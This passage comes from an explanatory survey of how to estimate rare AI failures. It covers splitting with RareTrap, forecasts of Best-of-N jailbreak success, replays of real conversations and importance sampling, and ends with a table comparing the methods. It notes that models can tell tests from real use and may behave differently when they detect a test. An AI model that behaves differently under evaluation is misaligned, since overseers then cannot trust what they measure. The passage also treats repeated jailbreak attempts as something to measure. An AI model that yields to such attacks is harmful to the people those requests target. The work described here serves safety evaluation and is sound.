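If no failure exists, the levels keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the estimate drops below a floor, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, and report zero. They acknowledge that this gives little protection against an attacker, since the failing inputs may have a probability below the floor or occupy no volume at all. Splitting has one advantage over CLEVER, which is that it uses scores instead of gradients, so Goodfellow's staircase would not make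 a fragile network look robust just by setting its gradients to zero.

### Splitting with only prompts and responses

A random walk needs small steps, but it isn't obvious how to take a small step from one text prompt to another. RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues' method, represents each prompt as 200 random numbers, which a fixed rule based on a second language model turns into 40 tokens. Small changes to the numbers then produce related prompts. The tester must be able to send prompts and read responses, but doesn't need access to the tested model's weights or probabilities.

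One of their results shows both how splitting works and how extrapolation can fail. They wanted to know how often OLMo-3-7B would produce at least 20,000 tokens. Among the first 1,000 prompts, the top tenth led to responses of at least 479 tokens. Among prompts above that level, the top tenth reached 992. Of the 1,000 prompts above the second level, 385 reached 20,000, which gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 ≈ 0.39%,

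or about one prompt in 260. The whole estimate took 2,800 responses.

Stopping after two levels and extrapolating would have given a badly wrong estimate. A response of 20,000 tokens would practically never occur under an exponential tail, which adds 513 tokens for each further factor of ten in rarity. Even with a power law, which multiplies the length by 2.07 each time, the probability would be about one in 1.3 million. A likely explanation is that some responses loop until they reach the length limit, while ordinary answers end on their own. The lengths of ordinary answers contain little information about how often a model loops.

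Splitting was hardly necessary at a probability of 0.39%, since 2,800 ordinary prompts would have produced about 11 failures. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behavior was so common that 200 ordinary samples were enough. The method was more useful for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in 3,000 at its high reasoning setting. The estimate used 3,700 responses, and ordinary sampling would have produced only about one failure in that many. Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four settings, but make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

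These probabilities depend heavily on the fixed rule that determines which prompts are common. Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when the rule was based on the model itself, but on 0.93% when the rule was based on a small Qwen model. A developer can use one rule to compare models, but can't use either percentage to predict how often customers will see outputs this long.

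### Extrapolating over repeated attempts

Extrapolation has worked well over a short range for a related problem: how many harmful requests a model will eventually answer if someone keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success on one attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests with at least one success in N attempts is then approximately

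1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers. The exponent α describes how many requests have a success probability near zero, much as in the power laws of Schaeffer and colleagues.

In practice, Feng and colleagues start from the measured share of requests that have succeeded after n attempts and extrapolate from it using only α. If 60% have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 40% shrinks to 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4 ≈ 16% by the thousandth attempt, so the forecast is that 84% will have succeeded.

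They tested this on 159 requests with three automated attackers, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline missed by 12.04 points, mainly because it gives no chance of later success to a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts. Part of the forecasts' accuracy comes from easy cases, since the true share was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge. The forecast was too low in nine of the 12, by up to six points.

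Extrapolating to ten times as many attempts is a modest step, and the Beta assumption may not hold in other data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found two groups of requests, one that succeeded on nearly every attempt and one that rarely or never did, which a single Beta distribution cannot describe. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success over repeated attempts did not follow a fixed power law. A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of succeeding, so the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows.

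The choice of judge can affect the estimate more than the choice of curve. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated sampling had a success rate of 100% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when the judge was a language model. As with ordinary sampling, a judge's false alarms can outnumber rare failures, and importance weights do not remove this error.

### Measuring behavior on real conversations

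All the sampling methods above depend on where the inputs come from. Williams and colleagues addressed this most directly by replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a new model. They also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to separate two sources of error. With a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Forecasts from replayed conversations were not always better than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, which takes much less compute. The replays predicted GPT-5.4's rate more accurately for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They were more useful when rates changed, and were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5.

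Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Inputs that someone has searched for or generated from random numbers may be just as conspicuous, and a model that detects a test could behave differently.

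Williams and colleagues propose finding failures too rare to measure directly by oversampling conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This is importance sampling within a pool of past conversations.

Suppose the pool holds 100 million conversations, and a filter that uses little compute flags 100,000 of them, which contain 90% of the failures. If the model fails in one conversation in 10 million, replaying the whole pool would produce about ten failures, nine of them in the flagged conversations. Replaying only the flagged ones would take a thousandth of the compute and give an estimate just 10% too low. But the developer has to know that the filter catches most failures. If a new model can do things that earlier models could not, the old conversations may contain nothing that reveals the new risk.

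### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main assumption | Likely error | Must the test produce failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement (Williams and colleagues) | Real conversations | About 100/p responses | Future use resembles past use | Reports zero for very rare failures | Yes |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples in tests | The altered model shows every important kind of failure | Usually too low if it misses one | Yes |
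| Splitting (Webb and colleagues, Eshra and colleagues) | A score for any chosen input | One more level per factor of ten | The score rises gradually toward failure | Too low if the walks miss a region | Yes |
| Extrapolation over attempts (Feng and colleagues) | Responses only | About 100 attempts per request | Success rates follow a Beta distribution | Slightly too low in most tests | Yes, for some requests |
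| Gumbel-tail method | An elicitation probability for each query | Hundreds or thousands of queries | The tail stays straight | Either direction | No |

Rare-event sampling is better when the tester knows the distribution of x and can reach the failures. The model supplies the distribution of responses, and the tester chooses the distribution of noise added to an image. But nobody has a formula for the probability that a future user will send a particular query, so a tester who invents or searches for a dangerous query cannot calculate how much weight to give it. A random walk through queries has the same problem, so RareTrap needs an artificial distribution. Extrapolation requires only a sample of queries, so testers can still use it for deployments larger than any existing pool of conversations.

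Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure each query's elicitation probability and then extrapolating over queries as Jones and colleagues do. The forecast would then cover every harmful wording instead of one fixed sentence or keyword. Angell and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would still rely on the same assumption about the tail.

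Sampling gives developers actual failures to study or train against, which a forecast does not. A single confirmed failure also proves that the behavior is possible, even if the estimate of its frequency is inaccurate. Producing failures can be dangerous, though. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model with access to live services could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so they use another model to simulate the services' responses.

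Where splitting is possible, the tester can also use it to check a fitted tail with little extra sampling. After fitting a line to the first 1,000 scores, the tester can run one more level and see whether the one-in-10,000 score falls on the line. With RareTrap's settings, each further factor of ten in rarity takes 900 more responses.
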